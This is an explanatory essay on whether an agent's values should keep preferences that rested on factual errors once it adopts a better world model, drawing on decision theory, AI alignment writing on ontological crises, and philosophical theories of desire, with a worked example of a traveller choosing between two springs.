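# Whether values carried into a better world model should keep preferences that rested on factual errors

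## What it means to carry a ranking into a better world model

In decision theory, an agent is a person or machine that ranks its options and acts on the ranking. The ranking depends on a world model, which is the agent's account of what exists, what state things are in and what its actions cause. Writers on artificial agents also call this an ontology. World models contain mistakes, and an agent that learns replaces its model with a better one. Because the agent framed its values in terms of the old model, they need some translation before they apply to the new one. Some of its preferences will have depended on the old model's mistakes. The four competing proposals for handling these preferences are to reproduce the old rankings unchanged, to keep the agent's basic preferences and recalculate the rest, to ask what the agent would want if it knew all the relevant facts, and to return to the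 attitudes it had before the error.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most decision theorists today use "utility" to mean only this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, the numbers need not measure pleasure or money, and the preferences need not be selfish. For someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, giving has the higher utility.

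Outcomes are rarely certain, so the agent needs probabilities too. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

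Even this small calculation involves a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't depend on the forecast, and a ranking of acts, which does. Once the chance of rain drops below one half, leaving the umbrella at home scores higher, though the walker dislikes getting wet as much as before. *Preference Change* (2023), by the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, describes the framework of Leonard Savage, the best-known version of the theory, as having a fundamental utility function for outcomes and an expected one for acts. Savage also separated belief from desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarizes it, beliefs are about states of the world, such as rain or no rain, and desires are about outcomes.

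To guide action under uncertainty, a ranking of outcomes has to include how far apart they are, not just their order. If the walker's utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the outcomes stay in the same order. But with the chance of rain still at 0.6, taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The absolute size of the numbers doesn't matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, keeps the acts in the same order.

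### De Blanc's translation problem

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) treats the problem of translating values between models mathematically. A programmer who writes a goal by hand has to express it in terms of a model the programmer understands. A capable agent will outgrow that model, and its utility function will then assign a number to every state in the old model but perhaps to none in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensory inputs, which stay the same kind of thing when the model changes. De Blanc finds that unsatisfactory because people who build agents want changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those.

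Call the old model O0 and the new one O1. The utility function U gives a number to each state of O0. De Blanc's proposal is to construct a map φ from O1 to O0 and read the old utilities through it:

new utility of s = U(φ(s)), for every state s of O1

The map φ goes from the new model to the old one because utilities are defined only for the old model's states. To value a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and uses its utility. The map can also send a new state half to one old state and half to another, in which case the new state gets the average of their utilities.

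Finding φ is the hard part. De Blanc ignores the names of the states and uses only what each model predicts will follow from each action and what it predicts the agent will sense in each state. A good map lets either model stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. A computer search adjusts the maps to make the mismatch as small as it can. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, but the corridor has five. The search matches the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent should still stand at the right-hand end.

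De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. The more recent *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also connects what one model describes with what another describes. It treats an ontology as a way of describing things by a list of numbers, one for each feature, and defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear function that turns each thing's description under one ontology into its description under another. Neither approach includes a condition on whether the agent would have had its old preferences without the old model's mistakes.

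### The traveller and the two springs

A sick traveller can drink from spring A or spring B, and exactly one of them cures the illness. The traveller values only getting well, with utility 1 for recovery and 0 for staying ill, and believes with probability 0.8 that A is the healing spring. A better world model then gives a probability of 0.3.

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is the healing spring | 0.8 | 0.3 |
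| Expected utility of drinking at A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility of drinking at B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Utility of getting well | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of staying ill | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of outcomes has not moved. The ranking of actions has reversed.

A "better" world model is one that is better supported by the evidence. Under the new model, spring A still has a 30% chance of being the healing spring, so a traveller who drank there might have recovered. The error was in the old probability, whether or not the traveller recovered.

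De Blanc's map φ is trivial in this case. Both models contain the outcomes of getting well and staying ill, so φ sends each outcome to itself and leaves the utilities unchanged. This doesn't settle which of the traveller's attitudes a translation should preserve, and there are three candidates.

One could preserve the traveller's past choices, so that if the traveller picked A over B last year, the translated values and the better model together lead to A again in the same situation. One could instead preserve the ranking of actions, which also covers actions the traveller never had occasion to choose between. Choices can conflict with this ranking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that an agent may choose the option it likes less because it falsely believes the better one is unavailable. A traveller who wrongly thinks A has run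 dry will drink at B even if A ranks higher. The remaining possibility is to preserve the ranking of outcomes, which for the traveller is a preference for health over illness.

Hausman's account of choice explains why these three candidates are so easy to confuse. Preferences among actions depend on preferences among their consequences and on beliefs about how probable those consequences are. As long as the beliefs don't change, all three candidates can be kept without deciding which of them mattered, but correcting the beliefs brings them into conflict.

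Let w be the traveller's utility of getting well and i the utility of staying ill. Under the better model, spring A has an expected utility of 0.3w + 0.7i and spring B has 0.7w + 0.3i, so A ranks higher only if i is greater than w. With only these two outcomes, keeping A on top means giving the traveller a preference for staying ill. The alternative is to distinguish outcomes by which spring the water came from and add a utility for drinking at A, which must exceed 0.4(w − i) to keep A on top. The traveller as described has no such preference for A, though choices alone may not show whether a traveller has one.

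De Blanc's procedure carries over the ranking of outcomes, since U is a function on states and the agent works out its actions again in the new model. Whether this removes the old error depends on what went into U. Suppose a programmer who believed that spring A heals had built a machine to fetch the water and had written "utility 1 for being at spring A". If the machine can see which spring it is at, a map fitted to the two models' predictions will match A with A, so A keeps its utility and the machine keeps going there. Correcting the false belief doesn't change the utility, because the belief was the programmer's reason for assigning it and was never part of U.

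### Belief-dependent preferences

A belief-dependent preference is one that would change if the agent corrected a factual belief and altered nothing else. The traveller's preference for drinking at A over drinking at B is belief-dependent because it reverses when the probability moves from 0.8 to 0.3 and the utilities stay the same. The preference for getting well over staying ill is not belief-dependent. Whether a correction changes a preference also depends on the size of the correction. If the better model had put the probability at 0.6, the old figure would still have been wrong, but the traveller would still have chosen A, by 0.6 to 0.4.

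Strohmaier and Messerli give a simpler example. Someone offers you a choice of two lottery tickets, one in each hand, and you have no preference between them. Then you learn that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and you want that one. You wanted a winning ticket all along, and only your information changed. They call the wish for a winning ticket a fundamental preference and the wish for the left-hand ticket a derived one. A fundamental (or basic) preference is for something for its own sake, and a derived preference comes from combining a basic preference with a factual belief.

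"Derived" and "belief-dependent" can usually be treated as the same thing without harm, but they can differ. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarian rule both for its own sake and because it seems better at fighting corruption. If the belief about corruption is false, correcting it removes one reason for the preference, but the citizen still prefers democracy for its own sake.

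The opposite case, in which information changes a person's basic preferences, is more awkward. Their example is an outgoing person who receives a letter with news of a loved one's death and loses all taste for company. The person had not valued company as a means to something else that the letter showed to be out of reach. Now suppose the news was false. Correcting the belief might or might not restore the old sociability, and recalculating expected utilities will not predict which, because the change did not come from expected utilities.

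One also cannot tell from the content of a preference whether it is basic. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine two believers who both want to do good and to obey God. The first thinks God commands what is good and wants to obey for that reason. The second wants to do good because God commands it. If both become convinced that God's commands and the good diverge, the first loses the reason for obeying and the second loses the reason for doing good. The correction undermines a different preference in each, even though they held the same two preferences and made the same factual mistake.

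### False beliefs and missing concepts

The traveller's two models both contain two springs, an illness and a cure, and differ only in a probability. Other changes of model can remove the concepts that an agent's values depend on. De Blanc describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not refer to them at all. The agent then cannot work out the utility of any state, however good its probabilities are.

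Decision theory has a similar division. Savage's framework takes the list of states and outcomes as given, and learning changes only the probabilities. Under the usual rule, conditionalisation, the agent's new degree of belief in anything is its old degree of belief on the supposition that what it has just learned is true. Discovering a state or outcome that the agent had never considered is a separate problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as unawareness. The agent has no old probability for the new possibility, so it has nothing to revise. The economists Karni and Vierø have proposed that such a discovery should leave the ratios among the old probabilities unchanged, and several philosophers dispute even that. De Blanc's corridor is a mild case, because the fifth place is new to the agent but "the right-hand end" still refers to a place.

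Real errors often combine a false belief with a term that refers to nothing. Suppose the traveller thought that spring A heals because a spirit lives in it, and there are no spirits. If the traveller only ever wanted to get well, those values are intact and only the belief about the spring needs correcting. If the traveller wanted to please the spirit, correcting a probability does not settle what should become of that wish. The question of whether to keep preferences that rested on factual errors is about cases where the agent held false beliefs but every term in the agent's values still refers to something.

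## The case for reproducing the old rankings

The simplest standard for a translation is that if the agent ranked one thing above another under the old model, the translated values should do the same under the new one. The old rankings at least provide a definite way to check a translation, and most discoveries about the world give people no reason to want different things.

### Heat and the default of leaving values alone

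Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, argues for a version of this standard in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016). He compares it to "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory has to reproduce existing observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Yudkowsky proposes that, similarly, people who learn what something is made of should by default go on valuing it as before.

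Suppose people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and merely feeling warm would not satisfy them. Then scientists find that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends against despairing that heat was an illusion and only moving particles exist, even though nobody gets a warm glow from picturing tiny objects bumping into one another. On his view, the heat is still there in the warm water, and it turns out to have parts. Someone who thought a warm summer better than a cold winter should still think so.

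The despairing reaction assumes that heat is worth wanting only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. That is a value judgement, not a finding of physics, and physics doesn't support it. People cared about warmth long before anyone had a theory of it, and it would be a strange coincidence if their picture of warmth had matched the fundamental description of the world. If a mismatch were enough reason to stop valuing something, we would have to stop valuing happiness too, since it involves neurons firing.

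Yudkowsky doesn't claim to prove the rule. An agent that had stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would one that cared about particle motion the way people care about warmth, so a confused person can't use consistency to choose which to become. He appeals instead to people who haven't made up their minds, arguing that it isn't sensible to end up assigning zero utility to everything. Some cases are harder. For example, if people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of fireplaces, they might reasonably change their minds about one of them on learning how different the two are.

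The rule is a sound default for discoveries about what things are made of. But the discovery about heat doesn't change what anyone expects in practice. Fires warm rooms as well as before, so people can keep their old choices, their old ranking of actions and their old ranking of outcomes all at once. The traveller's discovery changes what to expect from drinking at spring A, so there the three conflict. Yudkowsky makes an exception for moral theories that people built on factual mistakes.

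### The argument from caution

An agent that is free to call any past preference a mistake can rewrite its values at will. Suppose the traveller has promised to carry medicine to a village and now finds the detour tiresome. Some false belief probably contributed to the promise (perhaps the road looked shorter on the map), so the traveller could conclude that a better-informed person would never have wanted to help. A rule that old rankings must stand prevents the traveller from using that error as a reason to drop the preference for helping.

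The best-known argument of this kind is about politics. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, describes how people come to justify coercing others. They start from the reasonable thought that someone who does not pursue a goal such as public health might do so if better informed. Then they claim that the person's "real" self, of which the person may know nothing, already wants the goal. After that step, nothing the person says or does counts as evidence against the claim. Berlin accepted that overriding an ignorant wish may sometimes benefit someone, but he objected to treating what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. An agent revising its own values could reason the same way about its past self.

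Economists have a related dispute. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize economists who treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and then reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that economists who do this implicitly picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Their criticism concerns errors of reasoning, which are harder to establish than a false belief about a spring.

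Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, finds a similar difficulty for machines that learn what people want by watching them. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he points out that such a machine needs a model of human error to determine which parts of human behaviour to discard and which to keep. An agent that writes its own error model is therefore partly choosing its own values. But Christiano's argument also counts against keeping everything, because a machine that reproduces human behaviour perfectly can do no better than the humans it copies.

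Old behaviour may also reflect values that the agent never wrote down. Wei Dai's *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019) observes that people act partly on explicit goals and partly on habits and social roles, such as "environmentalist" or "academic". Someone who keeps only the explicit goals and dismisses the rest as muddled thinking may lose something they cared about. Even a preference that arose partly from a false belief can be worth keeping. The Arbital article gives the example of Christian theology, which helped to produce opposition to slavery. Someone who no longer believes the theology will probably still want to oppose slavery.

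These are good reasons to demand evidence before calling a preference a mistake, but weaker reasons to keep every old ranking. The traveller's correction came from evidence about the springs, and it leaves the traveller no discretion, because a fixed ranking of outcomes constrains the traveller as tightly as a fixed ranking of actions would.

### Procedures that use the past as a test

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that an agent could apply inverse reinforcement learning to itself. This method infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and researchers usually want to use it to help machines learn what people want. Armstrong imagined an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible and has been gathering shiny crystals with an ancient Greek's understanding of nature. It then learns quantum physics, and its old idea of a diamond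 no longer fits its model of the world. To revise its goal, it reviews its past behaviour and works out which utility function, defined over a quantum world, could explain what it did. Armstrong expected this to guarantee at least similar behaviour in similar circumstances.

Thomas Colthurst's proposal, from 2013, keeps the map φ from new states to old ones that de Blanc used. Suppose a robot wants to reach the far end of a line that it believes has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its utility at each position equals the number. It then finds that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and φ sends each new position to the old one that covers it, so that 10 to 19 all go to 1. Reading the old utilities through φ gives a staircase. The robot gains nothing by moving from 10 to 19, and then a full unit by moving from 19 to 20. (Split mappings of the kind de Blanc allows would soften some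 of the steps.)

Colthurst would let the new utilities U′ vary within each step, on one condition:

average of U′(y) over all new states y with φ(y) = x must equal U(x)

Many functions meet this condition, so the robot needs a prior over utility functions, which is an advance judgement of how plausible each one is. It then picks the most plausible function that meets the condition. Colthurst suggests favouring functions that are smooth, symmetric and simple. On the line, one smooth choice is U′(y) = y/10 − 0.45, which rises from 0.55 at position 10 to 1.45 at position 19 and averages exactly 1 over that step.

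Where the old model had no ranking, the new ranking depends entirely on the prior. In Colthurst's example, a robot that dislikes gambling with one resource discovers a second. Its old utilities don't determine how cautious it should be with the new resource.

Colthurst's condition preserves the utilities of outcomes, so it changes nothing in the springs case, and the traveller goes to B. It doesn't help when the utility function already contains the error, as with the water-fetching machine. In any finer model, the utilities of the states at A must still average 1, whatever effects the water turns out to have.

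A comment on Wei Dai's post describes a compromise between matching the past and simplicity. The agent compares what its present decision theory and a candidate replacement recommend across a range of situations, weighted by importance. The loss is high where the new recommendation is badly wrong by the present theory's standards. The agent switches if the gain in simplicity outweighs the average loss. After a change of world model, the agent would look for a simple decision theory in the new model that approximates its old actions.

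This leaves some room for correcting mistakes, but the scores still come from the old theory. In the springs example, the natural measure of the loss from moving to B is the gap between the old expected utilities, which is 0.6. Whether the traveller corrects the mistake depends on how much weight simplicity gets.

### Replaying the choice of spring

The traveller makes a good test for Armstrong's replay. The record contains one choice, A over B, which now has to make sense with probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Let a be the utility of a cure at A, b the utility of a cure at B, and 0 the utility of staying ill. If the choice of A was correct by the traveller's own values, then

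0.3 × a > 0.7 × b, so a > (7/3) × b

A cure at A must be worth more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much as a cure at B. The traveller never thought anything of the kind. The traveller thought that A was more likely to work, and the replay has turned this mistake into a taste. (It is the earlier bonus of 0.4 for drinking at A in another form, with the extra utility arriving only when the water works.)

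The taste then affects choices unrelated to the original error. Suppose the traveller later catches a different illness, which B always cures and A cures half the time. With b at 1 and a at 7/3, drinking at A has an expected utility of about 1.17 and drinking at B has 1, so the traveller gives up a certain cure for an even chance of one. The original traveller, knowing the same odds, would have gone to B, so the replay doesn't reproduce the old behaviour outside the situation it was fitted to.

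Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a parallel case in which a machine learns from human choices. A person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly compares two short paths on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers the path that goes left. Under one existing model of human choice, a machine that knows the grid doesn't wrap around in this way, and assumes the person knows this too, will infer a large reward on the left.

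A misplaced reward does more damage in some cases than in others. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which the demonstrators underestimated the randomness of their surroundings and the learner didn't account for this. The error in the inferred reward rose with the gap between how the demonstrators acted and how the learner's model predicted they would act, and small gaps led to small errors. Reproducing the old rankings might therefore do little harm when the old model was only slightly wrong.

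At the other extreme, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a small misplaced reward is disastrous. To reach a goal with a large reward, an agent must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, and after each visit to the goal it faces a long wait. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. The best plan then earns 99 every 102 steps, or just under 1 per step. If someone mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn about 1, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, and no plan does worse. The damage comes from treating a means as an end, and it can happen without anyone holding a false belief. The replay makes the same mistake when it adds value to a cure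 for coming from A.

### Explaining the agent's errors

Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for random slips, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. A defender of the replay can answer that the agent could count the choice of A as one of these slips. But suppose the traveller also sent ten sick companions to A on the same day. If B was better by the traveller's values, each of those decisions had a probability below one half, and ten in a row had a probability below 1 in 1,000. A taste for A explains them much better. The agent has to know about the belief behind the ten decisions to recognize them as a single mistake.

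When Armstrong published the idea, a commenter objected that the replay seems to move the difficulty of matching the two world models into the model of the agent's behaviour. The agent's errors will be strangely correlated, and explaining them will probably require describing the old world model and how it relates to the agent's goals in the new one, which is most of the original problem.

Experiments support the objection. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated a user with badly mistaken beliefs about what each action would do. A standard method failed to learn the user's goals when it assumed that the user understood the real environment, but succeeded when it accounted for the false beliefs. However, Reddy and colleagues had learned those beliefs from other tasks in which they already knew the goals. A method that tried to learn beliefs and goals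 together did much worse, since different combinations of the two can produce the same choices. Real people also make systematic errors of this sort. Twelve people who played a moon-landing game crashed often, and in the model fitted to their play, the game ran more slowly than it really did.

Marklund and Van Roy avoid the mistake on the grid by adding a separate term for how well the person expects things to go after the path ends. That expectation can be wrong without distorting the inferred goal. In effect, they no longer try to explain all of the person's choices by values alone.

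Armstrong replied to the commenter that he hoped for at least some gain, an extension of the old preferences and not just a translation back into the old model. That seems reasonable where the new model only adds detail. In a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he distinguishes a pure refinement from a change that also reveals errors in the old understanding. In a pure refinement, the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one when the agent ignores the added detail. A choice that made sense under the old model therefore still makes sense, and repeating it does no harm. Armstrong thinks new models usually reveal some errors as well, as the traveller's does.

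### Which ranking the case supports

The analogy with astronomy is itself a reason not to preserve everything. A new astronomy has to account for the sunrise, but it doesn't have to reproduce the old conclusion that the Sun travels around the Earth. The traveller's preference for A was also a conclusion, drawn from a wish to get well and a probability of 0.8. A better model of the springs gives a reason to change the probability, but not the wish.

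As another test, the Arbital article suggests imagining having grown up knowing the truth. People who had always known that heat is moving particles would presumably still prefer warm summers, but a traveller who had always known that A had only a 30% chance of being the healing spring would have preferred B.

The case therefore supports preserving the ranking of outcomes. The old choices and the old ranking of actions are evidence about that ranking, and the argument from caution supports taking them seriously unless the agent can identify a false belief that explains them. Armstrong's more recent position is close to this. Asked on AXRP how to extend someone's wish for a high bank balance to new circumstances, Armstrong answered that one would first have to find out which values made the person want the money.

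## The case for keeping basic preferences and recalculating the rest

Under this proposal, an agent keeps only its basic preferences and uses the better model to work out the derived ones again. The traveller still wants to get well but reconsiders which spring to drink from.

### Hume on unreasonable passions

In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone can never oppose a desire. He held that desires, which he called passions, don't represent anything, so they can't be false in the way that beliefs can. He thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person acting on it chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he added, the judgement is strictly speaking what's unreasonable, not the passion. On his view, even someone who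 would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger isn't being unreasonable if they make neither mistake.

Hume gives two examples that fit the traveller's case. In the first, a person longs for a fruit they think is delicious, and the longing stops once someone convinces them that it isn't. In the second, a person wills an action as a means to a good. This willing is "only secondary", and they become indifferent to the action when they discover that it won't produce the good. The traveller's preference for spring A is secondary in the same way.

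The proposal doesn't depend on Hume's further prediction that our passions give way "without any opposition" as soon as we see the mistake. That prediction is doubtful, because some attachments outlive the beliefs that caused them. An agent can work out that it no longer has a reason to drink at A even if it still feels drawn there.

### Replacing the probabilities

To correct an error, the agent replaces the old probabilities P with better ones, P′, and leaves the utilities U alone. The expected utility of an action a then changes by

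EU′(a) − EU(a) = sum over all states s of [P′(s) − P(s)] × U(outcome of a in s)

The value of spring A changes by (0.3 − 0.8) × 1 + (0.7 − 0.2) × 0 = −0.5, and the value of spring B rises by 0.5. An action whose outcome is equally good in every state keeps its value because the changes in probability add up to zero, so taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the forecast.

Unlike Armstrong's replay, this method doesn't give the traveller a new taste for A. But it assumes that U contains only basic preferences, which wasn't true of the water-fetching machine.

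### Murphy's simple desire theory

Philosophers of well-being have a related dispute about which desires it is good for a person to satisfy. On the simple desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they actually want. Many philosophers prefer a full-information version, which counts only what the person would want if they knew the facts. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the simple version with an argument that has four steps:

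1. Philosophers give two reasons for moving from actual to informed desires. Some actual desires rest on false beliefs, and some desires are missing only because the person lacks true beliefs.
2. The simple theory has a principled way of handling desires that rest on false beliefs, so these are no reason to abandon it.
3. The missing desires are no reason to abandon it either.
4. There is therefore no principled basis for the move, and the simple theory is the more straightforward of the two.

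The second step matters most for carrying values into a new model. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the field, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2014) describes a skier who wants snow only so that the skiing will be good on a coming trip. It snows, but the skier has had to cancel, so the snow does the skier no good. The usual response is to count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood reports Murphy's related solution, which is to deny that instrumental desires exist. On that view, the skier desired good skiing and believed that snow would bring it, but never desired snow.

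If Murphy is right, the traveller never had a desire to drink at A, only a desire to get well and a belief about A. Correcting the belief then leaves the traveller's desires unchanged, with no derived desire to carry over.

A less drastic thesis supports much the same conclusion. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox, 2020) examines the idea that an instrumental desire consists partly of the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. If so, a traveller who gives up the belief about A would lose part of what made up the desire to drink there, so any remaining pull towards A would have to be a different desire.

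Murphy also holds that a desire doesn't count for less merely because a false belief caused it. The objection to the traveller's preference for A should therefore be that it still depends on the false belief, not just that the belief caused it.

### Heathwood's polluted river

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the simple theory that satisfying people's actual desires is good for them, while allowing that some of those desires are instrumental. Critics try to refute the theory with cases like that of a thirsty person who wants to drink from a river, unaware that it is polluted and will make them ill. Drinking would clearly be bad for this person. Heathwood replies that satisfying a desire can be good in itself and still bad overall. The person's basic desire is to quench their thirst. Satisfying it does them some good, but the illness then frustrates other desires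 that together weigh more.

In the simplest form of the theory, each satisfied basic desire adds its intensity to the person's welfare and each frustrated one subtracts it. Suppose the thirst has an intensity of 5 and the desires that illness would frustrate have a total intensity of 8.

| | River is clean | River is polluted |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 5 + 8 = 13 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Go thirsty | −5 + 8 = 3 | −5 + 8 = 3 |

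Someone who thinks the river is clean prefers drinking to going thirsty, by 13 to 3. After that belief is corrected, going thirsty is better, by 3 to −3. The intensities are the same in both columns, so this calculation uses the recalculation formula with certainty in place of probabilities.

The desire to drink is worth keeping even if acting on it would be a mistake. Heathwood asks us to compare the opening minutes of two lives, both cut off before any illness starts. In one the person has a parched throat, and in the other they have just had a drink. The second is better. A translation that deleted the thirst as a product of ignorance would therefore lose something of value, and the loss would become clear as soon as somebody offered clean water.

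Heathwood's survey describes a similar case, in which a person badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. A full-information theorist can exclude this desire only if the person would stop wanting the pie on learning about the allergy, which they might not. Heathwood counts it as an advantage of the simple theory that it doesn't require guessing whether they would. Recalculation shares this advantage, since it uses only the person's present desires and the facts about cherries.

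### Preferences that follow revised beliefs

The computer scientists Lang and van der Torre give the most detailed formal account in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*. In their example, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the cook used old fish, and now wants not to eat it. There are four possible worlds, depending on whether the person eats and whether the fish is fresh. The model M = (W, N, P) consists of these worlds W and two orderings of them. The ordering N ranks the worlds by how normal, or plausible, the person thinks they are, and at first the worlds with fresh fish rank highest. The ordering P ranks them by preference, with eating fresh sushi first, not eating second, and eating old sushi last.

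A preference for eating over not eating compares sets of worlds, so it needs a further rule. In this example the person compares the most normal world in which they eat with the most normal world in which they don't. Before the news, that means eating fresh sushi against leaving fresh sushi, and eating wins. The news about the fish is a new belief α, and a revision operator, written *, reorders the worlds by plausibility to take account of it:

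M * α = (W, N revised by α, P)

The person now compares eating old sushi with leaving it and prefers to leave it, although the ordering P has not changed. Lang and van der Torre note that decision theorists know a numerical version of this process, in which probabilities change, utilities stay the same, and the expected utilities of actions change as a result.

There are different ways to compare sets of equally normal worlds. An optimistic comparison compares the best world on each side, a pessimistic one compares the worst, and a strong one requires every world on one side to be better than every world on the other. Lang and van der Torre work out which combinations of revision operator and comparison have certain reasonable properties. One is that a person who learns they have something they want should go on wanting it. This holds under all three comparisons if the revision keeps the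 old plausibility order both among the worlds that fit the news and among those that don't.

A cruder revision that treats all the excluded worlds as equally implausible can break the property. A person who has just learned that they have what they wanted may then compare it with a delightful but far-fetched alternative they used to ignore, and stop wanting what they have. A better world model therefore has to preserve or improve the agent's beliefs about what would have happened otherwise.

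Learning something one already took for granted can also change one's preferences, although it seems reasonable that it should not. Lang and van der Torre construct an abstract example, which fits a guest deciding whether to take food to a party. The guest expects there to be enough food, but only because they expect to bring some. From best to worst, the guest ranks the possible outcomes as bringing nothing and having enough, bringing food and having enough, bringing nothing and running short, and bringing food and still running short. So the guest prefers to bring food. Then the host mentions that there will be enough in any case. The guest already believed there would be enough, but now prefers to bring nothing.

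A more careful property rules this case out. The preference should survive if the agent already expected the news both supposing it gets what it prefers and supposing it doesn't. The guest expected there to be enough food only if they brought some. Finding out which preferences depend on an error therefore requires checking what the agent expected under each option, not just what it believed to be true.

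The model uses no numbers, so it is easy to apply but cannot account for unlikely disasters. Suppose clean water is worth 1, poisoned water −10 and going without 0. If the chance of poison rises from 1% to 20%, the expected utility of drinking falls from 0.89 to −1.2, and the agent should stop. But clean water is still the normal case, so an agent that compares only the most normal worlds will keep drinking. The numerical formula therefore works better for corrections that change the size of a risk.

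### Preferences held on a condition

Lang and van der Torre point out that whether preferences over states have changed depends on how finely one describes the states. If the language had a word for eating but not for freshness, the sushi eater's preferences over states would have reversed. The same issue arises for preferences that a person holds only on condition that something is true.

Suppose someone wants to go to an old friend's wedding, but only if the friend really wants them there, and falsely believes that the friend does. Correcting the belief reverses the preference, even though the preference isn't derived in the usual way, since going is not a means to being wanted. Writing the condition into the outcomes solves this problem. Say that going is better than staying at home by 1 if the friend wants the guest there, and worse by 1 if not. If the probability of being wanted is q,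 the expected advantage of going is q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above one half.

This calculation uses only the difference between the two options within each state. The guest doesn't have to decide how bad it is to be unwanted, because that applies equally to going and staying. But if the guest can change whether they are wanted, for example by making up an old quarrel, the comparison between being wanted and being unwanted matters, and the conditional preference doesn't determine that comparison.

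Conditions of this kind are common, and people rarely state them. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, give the example of Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. A translation that attached her utility to "drinks milk" would get her values wrong. Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, argues that typical desires have several clauses, and that when people get what they wanted and feel no better off, often only one clause has been fulfilled. But anyone who regrets a preference could claim afterwards that it had a condition they never thought of, so a clause needs some support from what the agent said, did or would have said at the time.

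The hardest case is a desire for something that the agent wants for its own sake but has misunderstood. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, argues that a follower of Hume can much more easily reject mistaken desires for means than mistaken desires for ends. Jian's solution is that many mistaken desires for ends are infeasible. Some European explorers of the late sixteenth century wanted to discover the golden kingdom of El Dorado in South America, but no such kingdom existed. Recalculation can accept this solution without deleting the desire. The explorers keep the utility they gave to finding El Dorado, but the better model gives that outcome a probability of zero whatever they do, so the desire stops affecting their choices.

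That doesn't help when the thing exists but differs from what the agent imagined. Jian describes someone who is committed to becoming a successful lawyer but wouldn't enjoy the work. If the person assigns utility to being a successful lawyer, the correction leaves that utility unchanged. If they assign it to being a lawyer who enjoys the work, the corrected probability of that outcome is low and the plan loses its appeal. Jian connects this to philosophers' disagreement over whether value depends on what a person would like once they got it or on what they are motivated to bring about. The recalculation formula is compatible with both views, but its result depends on which one determines U.

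### Preferences with basic and derived parts

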